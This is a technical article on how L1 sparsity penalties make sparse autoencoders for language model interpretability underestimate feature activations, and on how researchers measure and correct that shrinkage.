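# Activation shrinkage from L1 sparsity penalties in sparse autoencoders

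## Sparse autoencoders and the L1 penalty

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break down the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, into a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by a strength. Researchers then try to work out what each direction represents, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. The first SAEs for language models were trained with an L1 penalty, a term in the training objective that grows with the strengths. This keeps the sums short, but it also makes the strengths too low, an error called shrinkage or feature suppression.

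### Overlapping directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers represents a token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The simplest way to study such a vector, one entry (or neuron) at a time, mostly fails because single neurons respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that one neuron in a one-layer model fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

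The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. (A feature is roughly a property of the text that the network represents, though there is no agreed exact definition.) A space of n dimensions can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs pointing opposite ways. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

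When feature directions form a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with strength 1 also reads as about 0.31 along each neighbour. If features are rarely active together, these false readings stay small, and subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero can remove them. However, this also reduces the real feature's reading to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, describes this trade-off in trained toy models, where suppressing the interference shrinks the nonzero values. This shrinkage occurs without any sparsity penalty.

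It is uncertain how closely real language models match the toy models, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledged. Bricken and colleagues later found related features clustered together, whereas the toy models had spread them out evenly. But Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition from an SAE would be useful even if the superposition hypothesis turned out to be false.

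### How the autoencoder works

Sparse dictionary learning is the old problem of finding a set of directions such that every vector in a dataset is a sum of a few of them, each scaled by a strength. *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?* (Arpit, Zhou et al., 2016) describes the classical approach, which treats the strengths for each data point as separate unknowns and alternates between fitting the strengths and fitting the directions, holding the other fixed each time. An SAE instead uses an encoder to compute the strengths from the input in a single pass.

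Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classical methods and chose the SAE partly because it scales easily to very large datasets (they used 8 billion vectors). They also worried that a stronger, iterative method could recover features that the language model itself cannot access.

Call the vector to be rebuilt x, the *input activation*, and suppose it has n entries. The SAE has M hidden units, called *latents*, with M usually much larger than n. The encoder computes

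f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

and the decoder computes

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

The encoder first subtracts a learned offset, b_dec, which represents a typical input. For each latent, it then takes the dot product of the result with that latent's row of W_enc, adds a bias, and applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero. This nonnegative result is the latent's *activation*. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction, a column of W_dec, by its activation, sums the results, and adds the offset back. The output, x̂, is the reconstruction.

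Most latents should be zero on any given input. The set of active latents is the *support*, and its average size over many inputs is the *L0*. The *error term*, x − x̂, is the part of x that the reconstruction misses.

The main SAE that Bricken and colleagues analysed had 4,096 latents for 512 neurons. One latent corresponds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens. Of the tokens on which this latent was active, 81% were Arabic. That share rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where its activation was above 5. The strength of the activation therefore carries information beyond whether the latent is active, and an error in that strength distorts information that researchers use.

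In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) developed much the same method in parallel, using the Pythia family of small open models. They made the decoder matrix the transpose of the encoder matrix, reasoning that the same direction should both detect and define a feature. Bricken and colleagues let the two matrices differ. In their trained SAEs, latents with similar decoder directions had encoder directions that were angled away from one another, which reduces false detections between similar latents. In a replication published with their paper, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions (1 would mean the same direction). This suggests that the best direction for detecting a feature differs from the best direction for reconstructing it.

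### L1 in place of a count

Training has to make f(x) sparse, because nothing in the two formulas does. The natural objective would be to reconstruct x as well as possible with as few active latents as possible. But gradient descent can't directly minimize the number of active latents, because it adjusts each weight according to how the loss changes under a tiny change in that weight. If a tiny change moves an activation from 0.80 to 0.79, the count stays the same. The count changes only when an activation reaches or leaves zero, where it jumps. Its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump.

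Searching directly over sets of active latents is no better, because there are more than 10^53 ways to choose 20 latents out of 4,096. The exact problem is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time.

The standard way out is to penalise the sum of the activations in place of their number. The loss for one input becomes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁,

where the first term is the squared length of the error term, and ‖f(x)‖₁, the L1 norm, is simply the sum of the activations, since none of them is negative. The coefficient λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. This sum does have a slope. Each active latent adds λ to the loss for every unit of activation, and the rate stays the same all the way down to zero, so a latent that contributes little to the reconstruction ends up switched off. A penalty on the squares of the activations would fade as they got small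 and leave many of them slightly above zero.

Penalizing the sum of the activations favors reconstructions that use few latents. Suppose that the input, after the offset is subtracted, is a vector of length 4, and that all decoder directions have length 1. A latent that points exactly along the vector can reconstruct it with an activation of 4. Two latents at right angles to each other, each 45 degrees from the vector, need activations of about 2.83 each, or 5.66 in total. The activations can never sum to less than the length of the vector they reconstruct, and a single latent pointing in the same direction reaches that minimum. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments and theory for the claim that reconstruction with an L1 penalty can recover the features that generated the data.

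L1 is the sum of the latents' absolute activations, while L0 is the number of active latents. One latent at 4 and four latents at 1 have the same L1 penalty, but L0 is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, call L1 an imperfect approximation of L0.

Values of λ are not directly comparable between papers. Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the entries of the vector but sum the feature activations, so on their 512-entry vectors a coefficient of 0.004 corresponds to about 2 in the formula above. The scale of the inputs also matters, because doubling every input activation while keeping λ fixed halves the penalty relative to the squared error.

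### Why decoder directions need a fixed length

As written, the loss lets training reduce the L1 penalty without making the activations sparser. For example, if training rescales the encoder so that a latent's activation falls from 2 to 0.02, and stretches its decoder direction from length 1 to length 100, the latent contributes the same vector to the reconstruction but its penalty is a hundredth of what it was. Training could continue this way until the penalty was almost zero, without switching off any latents.

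Both founding papers close the loophole by holding every decoder direction to length 1. Bricken and colleagues at first reset the lengths after each training step. They got a slightly lower loss by also removing, before the step, the part of the gradient that would have changed the lengths. Another solution is to let the lengths vary and weight the penalty by them. The penalty is then λ times the sum of f_i(x)‖d_i‖, where d_i is the decoder direction of latent i, so lengthening a direction and shrinking its activation to match leaves the penalty unchanged.

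When the decoder vectors are fixed at unit length, each activation equals the length of the vector that its latent adds to the reconstruction. The SAE then can't lower the L1 penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder vectors to compensate. For a given set of decoder directions, it can lower the penalty only by using a different set of latents or by shrinking what they add to the reconstruction.

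### Judging a trained autoencoder

Sparsity is easy to measure, since L0 needs only counting. For accuracy, researchers look at the size of the error term, but they also want to know whether the missing part matters to the language model. The common test splices the SAE into the model: let the model run up to the chosen layer, replace the input activation with the reconstruction, let the model finish, and record how well it predicts the next token. *Loss recovered* puts the outcome on a scale:

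1 − (CE_SAE − CE_original) / (CE_zero − CE_original).

CE is the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of prediction error. It is computed with the original vector, with the SAE's reconstruction in its place, and with a vector of zeros in its place. If the loss were 3.0 with the original vector, 3.42 with the reconstruction and 5.0 with zeros, loss recovered would be 79%.

The main SAE of Bricken and colleagues scored 79% on loss recovered, and a much wider one with 131,072 latents scored 94.5%. They consider such figures overestimates, because replacing a layer with zeros gives an unusually bad baseline. An SAE can score in the high nineties and still degrade the model considerably. The largest SAE from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on GPT-4. Yet with its reconstructions spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10%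 of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

A low L0 can also be misleading because, as Arpit and colleagues noted, a network can look sparse simply because most of its units never activate for any input. A unit like this in an SAE is called a *dead latent*, and it wastes capacity. Bricken and colleagues found that 168 of their 4,096 latents never activated on any of 100 million examples, even though they had reset unused latents several times during training. Gao and colleagues use a looser definition, counting a latent as dead if it doesn't activate in 10 million tokens. They found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE with countermeasures.

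### A feature rebuilt at half strength

Nearly all later work on SAEs builds on the L1 SAEs of 2023, but most large releases since 2024 use other methods. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang et al., 2026), a release from Alibaba for the Qwen3 models, compares five popular open collections: Llama Scope, Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2, Qwen-Scope and its own. Two use TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations. The other three use JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold. The paper's own SAEs, for instance, penalize L0 directly, using an approximate gradient because L0 is a count and has no useful gradient. The paper still introduces SAEs with the L1 loss, as the textbook form, before departing from it.

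Gao and colleagues list several reasons for abandoning L1. It is awkward to tune, for one, since λ controls L0 only indirectly. Another is the bias in the activations, and this appears even in the smallest SAE possible, an example that Rajamanoharan and colleagues use. Take one latent, already pointing the right way, and one feature with a *true strength* of 1. (True strength means the activation that would represent the feature correctly. Outside made-up data nobody knows it.) Set λ to 1. If the latent's activation is f, the loss is

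(1 − f)² + f.

At f = 1 the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is 1, all from the penalty. At f = 0 the SAE ignores the feature and the loss is again 1, all from the reconstruction error. The loss is lowest at f = 1/2, where the error is 1/4 and the penalty is 1/2, for a total of 3/4. Training therefore settles on half the correct activation and leaves the other half of the feature in the error term. This doesn't make the SAE any sparser, because the latent is active at 1/2 just as it would be at 1.

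## Why the penalty lowers every activation

The latent in that example lost half its activation because its feature had a true strength of only 1. With the same λ, a feature of strength 10 would get an activation of 9.5, which is only 5% too low. The activation is 1/2 too low in both cases because the difference depends on λ and not on the feature, at least as long as the active latents don't overlap.

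### One latent

Call the true strength g, and suppose that the latent's decoder direction already matches the feature's. If the latent's activation is f, the loss for one input is

(g − f)² + λf.

At f = g the reconstruction is perfect. Lowering f from there by a small amount ε adds ε² to the squared error and takes λε off the penalty. With λ = 2 and ε = 0.1, that adds 0.01 and saves 0.2. A small enough cut always lowers the loss, however strong the feature, because a squared error grows very slowly near zero. Further cuts cost more and more, while the saving per unit stays the same. The two balance where the slope of the loss,

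−2(g − f) + λ,

equals zero, which happens at f = g − λ/2. The loss is a parabola in f, so this is its only minimum.

If g is below λ/2, the minimum lies at a negative activation, which a ReLU can't output. The loss then rises as soon as f leaves zero, so the best activation is zero. One formula covers both cases:

f = max(g − λ/2, 0).

This rule is called the *soft threshold*. *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint* (Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol, 2004) gives the same rule for removing noise from a signal. That version also handles negative coefficients, which move up towards zero by the same amount.

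The shortfall is constant, so weak features lose a larger share of their strength. For λ = 2:

| True strength | Activation | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10% |
| 4 | 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 83% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 100% |

In this calculation, the shortfall doesn't depend on how often the feature occurs. If the feature is present in a fraction p of inputs and the latent is off in the rest, the average loss is p times the loss above. Multiplying a function by a positive constant doesn't move its minimum, so a latent that fires once in a million tokens should have the same shortfall as one that fires once in ten.

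This calculation ignores the decoder's offset, b_dec, which the SAE adds to every reconstruction and which the L1 penalty doesn't apply to. Training can lower the loss a little by moving part of the feature into the offset, which leaves less for the latent to supply. The best activation then becomes g − λ/(2(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of inputs that contain the feature. The shortfall grows by only about 1% for a feature present in 1% of inputs, but doubles for one present in half of them. Most latents are rare enough for the offset's effect to be negligible. However, in experiments on Pythia-70m, frequently active latents needed more correction than rare ones, so the calculation for a single latent evidently omits something.

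If an implementation averages the squared error over the n entries of the vector, as Bricken and colleagues do, a coefficient c corresponds to λ = cn, so the shortfall is cn/2. For vectors of 512 entries and c = 0.002, the shortfall is 512 × 0.002 / 2 = 0.512. With their coefficient of 0.004, it would be 1.024, so an activation of 5 would correspond to a true strength of about 6.

In some of their experiments, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also divided the squared error by the average length of the input vectors. The shortfall is then cn/2 times that average length. The vectors that pass between the layers of Gemma-7B have n = 3,072 entries, so with c = 0.00005, one of the settings they used, the shortfall is 7.7% of the average length. In the one-latent calculation, any feature weaker than that disappears.

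### Two features at right angles

Suppose an input contains two features with true strengths of 10 and 2, their latents have perpendicular decoder directions, and λ = 2. An error along one direction doesn't change the error along the other, so each activation can be optimized separately, as Daubechies and colleagues note for perpendicular directions in general. The loss is lowest when the activations are 9 and 1. The squared error is then 1 + 1 = 2 and the penalty is 2 × (9 + 1) = 20, for a total of 22. A perfect reconstruction would have no squared error but a penalty of 2 × (10 + 2) = 24.

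The penalty lowers the two activations from 10 and 2 to 9 and 1, so the first feature appears nine times as strong as the second instead of five times. The reconstruction is shorter than the input and points in a different direction, about 6 degrees from the first latent instead of about 11. Because the ratio between the activations has changed, multiplying both by the same factor cannot restore their original values.

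A smaller λ would bring the activations closer to the features' true strengths. With λ = 0.2, strengths of 10 and 2 would give activations of 9.9 and 1.9. But the SAE would also activate a latent for any reading above λ/2 = 0.1, including small readings caused by overlap with other features. An L1 penalty that removes false readings up to a given size also lowers every remaining activation by that amount.

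A penalty on the number of active latents would add λ to the loss for each active latent, whatever its activation. The best activation would then be the full g, or zero if g² is less than λ. This rule, called the *hard threshold*, removes small activations without shrinking the others. With λ = 2, the cut-off for g is about 1.41, so the two activations would stay at 10 and 2.

### Overlapping latents

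An SAE has more latents than dimensions, so many of its decoder directions overlap. To see what this does to the shortfall, take a fixed decoder and a known support. Let D be the matrix whose columns are the active decoder directions, and let x be the input activation with the offset already subtracted. The matrix G = DᵀD holds the inner products of the active directions. Its diagonal entries are 1, because every direction has length 1, and the other entries are the cosines of the angles between pairs of directions. Setting the slope of the loss to zero for every active latent gives

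Gf = Dᵀx − (λ/2)**1**,

where **1** is a vector of ones. As long as none of the active directions is a combination of the others, G has an inverse, and

f = G⁻¹Dᵀx − (λ/2)G⁻¹**1**.

*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) derives this formula for the Lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. The paper multiplies the squared error by 1/2, so its λ corresponds to λ/2 here.

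The first term is the least-squares solution, the strengths that would best reconstruct the input from these latents without the penalty. These are the true strengths when the directions and the support are right and the input contains nothing else. The second term is the shortfall caused by the penalty.

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) removes the second term in practice. Its method finds the activations for each input with an iterative solver instead of an encoder, then refits the nonzero ones without the penalty while keeping them nonnegative. The solver's activations need this correction even when it has picked the right latents. Since the method has no encoder, the shrinkage must come from the objective.

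For two latents whose directions have cosine ρ, the formula gives each a shortfall of

(λ/2)/(1 + ρ).

At the optimum, the reconstruction error has a component of exactly λ/2 along every active direction. If both activations are too low by δ, the first latent's shortfall contributes δ to the component along the first direction, and the second's contributes ρδ. So δ(1 + ρ) must equal λ/2.

Suppose the strengths are again 10 and 2, with λ = 2. If ρ = 0.5, each activation shrinks by 0.67, to 9.33 and 1.33. If ρ = −0.5, each shrinks by 2, to 8 and 0, so the weaker latent switches off. Activations shrink more when latents point partly in opposite directions because the latents partly cancel in the reconstruction, so lowering both changes the reconstruction relatively little while still reducing the penalty by the full amount.

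The effect can grow with more latents. If k active directions have the same cosine ρ with one another, the shortfall is (λ/2)/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). For example, twenty latents with a cosine of 0.05 would each lose about half as much as they would if they were perpendicular. Some real overlaps are positive and others negative, so some latents will lose more than λ/2 and others less.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit of SAEs on toy data, describes the L1 penalty as pushing every active coefficient towards zero. That is true of the direct push on each latent, and every activation does fall when the latents are perpendicular or there are only two. With three, overlap between the latents can make one activation rise. Suppose that three latents each have a true strength of 10, that the first has a cosine of 0.6 with each of the others, and that those two are perpendicular.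 With λ = 2, the activations are 10.71, 8.57 and 8.57. The first direction lies between the other two, so raising its activation replaces part of both of them at a lower total penalty. The sum of the activations still falls, from 30 to about 27.9. Usually every activation falls, but only the fall in the sum is guaranteed for any overlaps, as long as the same latents stay active.

These formulas also treat the decoder as fixed. But its directions change during training, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the penalty may have made them worse, which no change to the activations would fix.

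### How an encoder carries out the subtraction

The formulas give the best activations for one input at a time. An SAE has to produce them for every input with the same encoder weights, in one pass per input. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) describes SAE training as learning a fast approximation to the Lasso solution.

For perpendicular latents, the approximation can be exact. If a latent's encoder row equals its decoder direction and its bias is −λ/2, the dot product gives g, the bias lowers it to g − λ/2, and the ReLU sets negative results to zero. This is the soft threshold. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (Goroshin and LeCun, 2013) notes that a ReLU with a bias behaves like a one-sided soft threshold. Autoencoders trained on images of handwritten digits learned nearly identical features with either function.

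When latents overlap, the encoder can only approximate the correct strengths, because these depend on G⁻¹, and G changes with which latents are active while the encoder's weights stay fixed. The approximation is harder when directions nearly coincide. If two latents have a cosine of 0.95, a change of 0.1 in the difference between their readings (the dot products of the input with their decoder directions) should change the difference between their activations by 2. Chaudhry and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions. All the methods they tried worked well when the directions were unrelated, but when they added a large shared component to every direction, SAEs with L1-type penalties became very sensitive to their training settings. That is far more overlap than superposition requires, so the experiment shows where single-pass encoders break down but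 provides little evidence about the size of the error in a typical SAE.

A negative bias also filters out interference from overlapping features, as the subtraction did in the pentagon example. Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that this causes a problem because a ReLU uses the same number as the threshold for activating the latent and as the zero point for measuring its strength. In their toy example, one feature is present half the time. When it is absent, interference scatters the readings around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, the readings are scattered around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

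With the threshold at 0, the latent gets the strength right when the feature is present but also activates on half of the inputs where it is absent. A threshold of 1 cuts those false activations to about 16%, but a reading of 2 now becomes an activation of 1. Doubling the encoder's output brings that back to 2. However, it also turns a reading of 1.5 into 1 and a reading of 2.5 into 3, so weaker instances of the feature come out too low and stronger ones too high. (A JumpReLU avoids this by using separate numbers for the threshold and the zero point.)

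With the threshold fixed at 1, the multiplier that minimizes squared reconstruction error on inputs containing the feature is about 1.8 rather than 2. The average activation is then about 10% too low, even though this calculation includes no penalty.

How much of this happens in real SAEs is unclear. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say they haven't tested the toy model empirically and that real features are probably present much less than half the time. More seriously, they say an SAE trained without a penalty might not learn such a high threshold, because activating on interference reproduces part of the input and so lowers the reconstruction error. But if other latents already reproduce the interfering features, a false activation adds the same material twice, and a negative bias helps even with λ = 0.

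### Other causes of low activations

Interference from other features adds noise to the encoder's input, which can also lower activations. Statisticians call this effect regression dilution. When the quantity used to make a prediction is noisy, the best-fitting slope is too low.

Suppose a feature has strength 2 whenever it is present, interference adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every reading, and the encoder multiplies the reading by a slope. If the feature is present in half the inputs, the slope that minimizes squared error is 0.89, which gives an average activation of 1.78 when the feature is present. If it is present in 1% of inputs, the best slope is only 0.14, because nearly all the readings are pure noise and a larger slope would add more error on those inputs than it removed on the rest.

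A ReLU with a threshold of 1 blocks most of the noise. For the feature present in 1% of inputs, more than two-thirds of the readings that pass the threshold still occur when the feature is absent, though most of these pass only narrowly. The best scale now gives average activations of about 1.61 for the common feature and 1.45 for the rare one. The threshold causes part of this shortfall, as before, and dilution causes most of the difference between the two features.

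Unlike the soft threshold, dilution therefore depends on how often a feature occurs, and it remains when λ is zero. The low slope already minimizes the squared error given the information available to the encoder, so retraining the encoder's scale without the penalty would not change it. Raising the activations to their true strength would make the average reconstruction worse.

A decoder direction that doesn't quite match the feature also lowers the activation. If the cosine between them is 0.9, the activation that best reconstructs a feature of strength 10 is 9, even with no penalty. A perfectly aligned latent would have the same activation with λ = 2. Bal counts a toy feature as recovered if a decoder direction has a cosine of at least 0.90 with it, so the latent for a recovered feature can have an activation 10% too low from misalignment alone.

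Finally, another latent may have taken over part of the feature's role. Bal discusses feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues found in SAEs trained on language models. A latent that seems to represent a general concept fails to activate on some inputs where the concept is plainly present, because a more specific latent represents it there. The pressure for sparsity causes this too, but by changing which latents are active (the support), so refitting the strengths of the active latents leaves the missing one at zero.

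## Measuring shrinkage in trained autoencoders

Nobody knows the true strengths of the features in a language model, so researchers have to infer shrinkage indirectly. They can compare the lengths of the reconstructions and the inputs, measure how much rescaling would improve the reconstructions, or refit the activations without the penalty and see whether they increase. These measures can disagree about the same SAE because each is also affected by other errors or misses some of the shrinkage.

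### Comparing lengths

If every activation is too low, the reconstruction should be too short. The simplest measure is therefore the norm ratio, the length of the reconstruction divided by the length of the input activation. Over many inputs, it is

r = √(E‖x̂‖² / E‖x‖²),

where E means the average over inputs. In the earlier example with perpendicular features of strength 10 and 2 and λ = 2, the activations are 9 and 1, so the norm ratio is √(82/104) = 0.89.

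An SAE with no shrinkage can have the same ratio. Suppose the input contains a feature of strength 10 and a perpendicular one of strength 5, and the SAE has no latent for the second. The input has length √125 ≈ 11.18. If the SAE reconstructs the first feature perfectly, the reconstruction has length 10, so the ratio is again 0.89. Raising the active latent's activation would make the reconstruction worse.

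Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that this happens in any imperfect SAE. Call the reconstructions unbiased if multiplying them all by a common factor can't reduce the average squared error. The error term then has an average dot product of zero with the reconstruction, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

E‖x‖² = E‖x̂‖² + E‖x − x̂‖².

Any error therefore makes the reconstructions shorter than the inputs. In the example, the SAE leaves 25 of the 125 units of squared norm unexplained, so the reconstructions are √0.8, or about 0.89, times as long as the inputs.

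SAEs often miss enough of the input to lower the norm ratio (the reconstruction's norm divided by the input's) even without shrinkage. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, on several language models. The SAEs left 12% to 33% of the variance unexplained, excluding one dominant direction in each model. An unbiased SAE that missed this share of the squared norm would have a norm ratio between 0.82 and 0.94. A ratio of 0.85 could therefore come from shrinkage, missing features, or both. A ratio of 1 doesn't rule out shrinkage either, because latents that activate on interference add length to the reconstruction and can offset it.

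### Relative reconstruction bias

A better question is whether making the reconstructions longer would improve them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues define the relative reconstruction bias, γ, as the number by which one should divide every reconstruction to minimize the average squared error. To find it, multiply the reconstructions by a factor s and expand the error:

E‖sx̂ − x‖² = s²E‖x̂‖² − 2sE[x̂·x] + E‖x‖².

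The slope with respect to s is zero at s = E[x̂·x] / E‖x̂‖². Since γ is the inverse of the best factor,

γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂·x].

If γ is 0.8, for instance, multiplying every reconstruction by 1.25 gives the lowest error. Calculating γ takes little compute because the dot product can be calculated from the lengths of x and x̂ and the squared error, so researchers can track γ during training.

In the example with the missing feature, E‖x̂‖² and E[x̂·x] are both 100, so γ is correctly 1. A misaligned decoder direction doesn't lower γ either. For the earlier latent whose direction had a cosine of 0.9 with its feature, both averages are 81, so γ is 1, while the norm ratio is 0.9.

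The two measures are related by

r = γc, where c = E[x̂·x] / √(E‖x̂‖² E‖x‖²).

c is a kind of average cosine between the reconstructions and the inputs. It falls below 1 when the reconstructions point in a different direction from the inputs, for example because features are missing. The norm ratio mixes this error in direction with the error in length, and γ separates them.

With an L1 penalty and the best possible activations, γ is always below 1. As the previous section showed, the error then has a component of λ/2 along every active direction. Its dot product with the reconstruction is therefore λ/2 times the sum of the activations. If we subtract the decoder's offset from both x and x̂, this gives

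γ = E‖x̂‖² / (E‖x̂‖² + (λ/2)E‖f‖₁),

however much the latents overlap. For activations of 9 and 1, it gives 82/(82 + 10) = 0.89.

Real encoders don't find the best activations, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues observed the expected pattern. On GELU-1L, a small one-layer language model, SAEs with an L1 penalty had γ below 1, and it fell further as λ rose and L0 fell. (Gated SAEs, the paper's own design, stayed close to 1.) They also trained L1 SAEs on Pythia-2.8B, a larger model with 2.8 billion parameters. For SAEs of equal width on the outputs of its attention layers, γ was as follows:

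| Layer | λ = 0.00003 | λ = 0.00006 | λ = 0.00008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.930 | 0.848 | 0.827 |
| 12 | 0.848 | 0.802 | 0.780 |
| 16 | 0.868 | 0.813 | 0.798 |
| 20 | 0.899 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| 28 | 0.817 | 0.771 | 0.747 |

The paper uses these values of λ with a rescaled squared error, so they aren't comparable with the λ = 2 in the examples. At layer 16, L0 fell from 63 to about 15 across the row. A narrower SAE at the same layer, with λ = 0.00045, had a γ of only 0.554, but it averaged 0.3 active latents per input and damaged the model's predictions slightly more than a vector of zeros would. Among usable SAEs at these sites, the best common correction was an increase of 8% to 34%.

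A single correction applied to all latents fits few of them well. Dividing the activations of 9 and 1 by their γ of 0.89 gives 10.1 and 1.12, but the true strengths are 10 and 2. The strong latent is now 1% too high, while the weak one has only gone from 50% too low to 44% too low. The correction still removes 61% of the squared error. γ is close to the strong latent's own ratio of 0.9 because each latent counts roughly in proportion to the square of its strength. Weak latents can therefore shrink severely even when γ is near 1.

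### Inputs that dominate the average

The same weighting applies to whole inputs. If one token in a thousand has an input activation with 100 times the norm of the others, it contributes about ten times as much to E‖x‖² as all the other tokens combined. A fixed shortfall is also a negligible fraction of such a large norm, so this token pulls γ towards 1 if the SAE reconstructs it well.

Language models can produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector at a few token positions, often including the first. In the middle layers of the ten models Delisle and Tan tested, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. Their SAEs reconstructed this direction almost exactly, which made the overall scores high even though the SAEs reconstructed the rest much less well. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total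 variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

Delisle and Tan didn't measure γ, but the arithmetic carries over. Suppose that 96% of the squared norm lies along a direction that the SAE reconstructs perfectly, and that everything else comes out at half its proper length. Then

γ = (0.96 + 0.04 × 0.25) / (0.96 + 0.04 × 0.5) = 0.99.

The decoder's unpenalized offset can hide shrinkage in the same way. If the inputs have a large average, the offset can reproduce it in full and raise γ.

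This could partly explain why the L1 SAEs on Pythia-2.8B seem to shrink activations less in the residual stream (the vectors that pass between layers), where γ ranged from 0.92 to 1.02, compared with 0.75 to 0.93 in the table above. Delisle and Tan didn't test this model, but in the 160M, 1.4B and 6.9B versions of Pythia, the dominant direction accounted for 93% to 96% of the variance in the middle layer. The expected trend is also less regular in the residual stream. At layer 16, in three SAEs of equal width, γ rose from 0.940 to 0.975 as λ doubled. The share of live latents also rose, from 37% to 68%, so λ wasn't the only difference between the SAEs.

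The results for L1 SAEs on Gemma-7B are stranger. Some had γ well above 1, which would mean that their reconstructions were too long. The highest value was 2.18, in the residual stream at layer 20. The average squared error equals

E‖x‖² + (γ − 2)E[x̂·x],

so when γ exceeds 2, an SAE has a larger squared error than it would if it always output zeros. Yet this SAE scored 96% on loss recovered, where a vector of zeros scores 0%. The likeliest explanation is that the SAE reconstructed most inputs reasonably well and badly overshot a few enormous ones. Those inputs would dominate the average squared error but not the average prediction loss. Reconstructions that were all twice too long could also do fairly little damage, because language models rescale their vectors at each layer, but training on squared error ought to have corrected such a simple mistake.

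Poor training probably also contributed. Ten of the L1 SAEs on Gemma-7B had γ above 1.1, and in nine of them fewer than a quarter of the latents were alive. I don't read these values as evidence against shrinkage, because an average that a few inputs can distort this much is a poor measure of the typical activation.

Researchers can reduce the problem by scaling every input to length 1 before it reaches the SAE, as Gao and colleagues do, so that a long vector counts no more than a short one. Leaving out the first token is simpler but less dependable. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%. Researchers can also remove the dominant direction from both x and x̂ before computing γ, as Delisle and Tan do for the reconstruction error.

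### Refitting the strengths

Both the norm ratio and γ describe reconstructions, and they give one number for a whole SAE. Support-frozen refinement looks at the activations themselves. Gao and colleagues carry it out as follows:

1. Run the encoder on an input and record which latents are active.
2. Hold this support and the decoder fixed.
3. Adjust the strengths of the active latents to minimize the squared error, with no sparsity penalty. Gradient descent does this in small steps, and any strength that would become negative goes back to zero.
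4. Compare the new strengths with the encoder's activations.

For activations of 9 and 1, refinement recovers the true strengths of 10 and 2. With overlapping latents, it finds the least-squares solution G⁻¹Dᵀx from the previous section, as long as no strength reaches zero. If the encoder's activations were the best possible under the L1 penalty, refinement would change them by exactly the shortfall, (λ/2)G⁻¹**1**. Refinement also makes the error perpendicular to the reconstruction on every input, whereas dividing by γ does so only on average.

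Gao and colleagues compared SAEs that used a ReLU and an L1 penalty with TopK SAEs. Refinement raised the ReLU SAEs' activations on average, as expected if the penalty had lowered them. It changed the TopK SAEs' activations less, and in no consistent direction. It reduced the reconstruction error and improved the language model's next-token predictions for both kinds of SAE.

Even after refinement, the ReLU SAEs reconstructed their inputs less well than the TopK SAEs, so low activation strengths explain only part of the difference. The rest must come from the choice of active latents or from the decoder directions, neither of which refinement changes.

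Because refinement holds the support fixed, it also can't detect the most extreme shrinkage, where the penalty has switched a latent off. It can also push the remaining latents too high. For example, if two latents have a cosine of 0.5, their features have strengths of 10 and 0.6, and λ = 2, the penalty switches off the weak latent and gives the strong one an activation of 9.3. Refinement raises this to 10.3, because the strong latent now also reproduces part of the missing feature. The measured shrinkage is therefore 1, although the activation was only 0.7 too low.

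### Why TopK also improves

Bal repeated the test on toy data in July 2026 and reported the sizes of the changes. A small network compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions. Each feature was absent 95% of the time, and the network learned to represent 22 of them and dropped the rest. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the 8-dimensional vectors and refined their activations on 5,000 new inputs:

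| SAE | L0 | Change in strengths | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.23 | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK | 4.00 | −0.05% | 64.8% |

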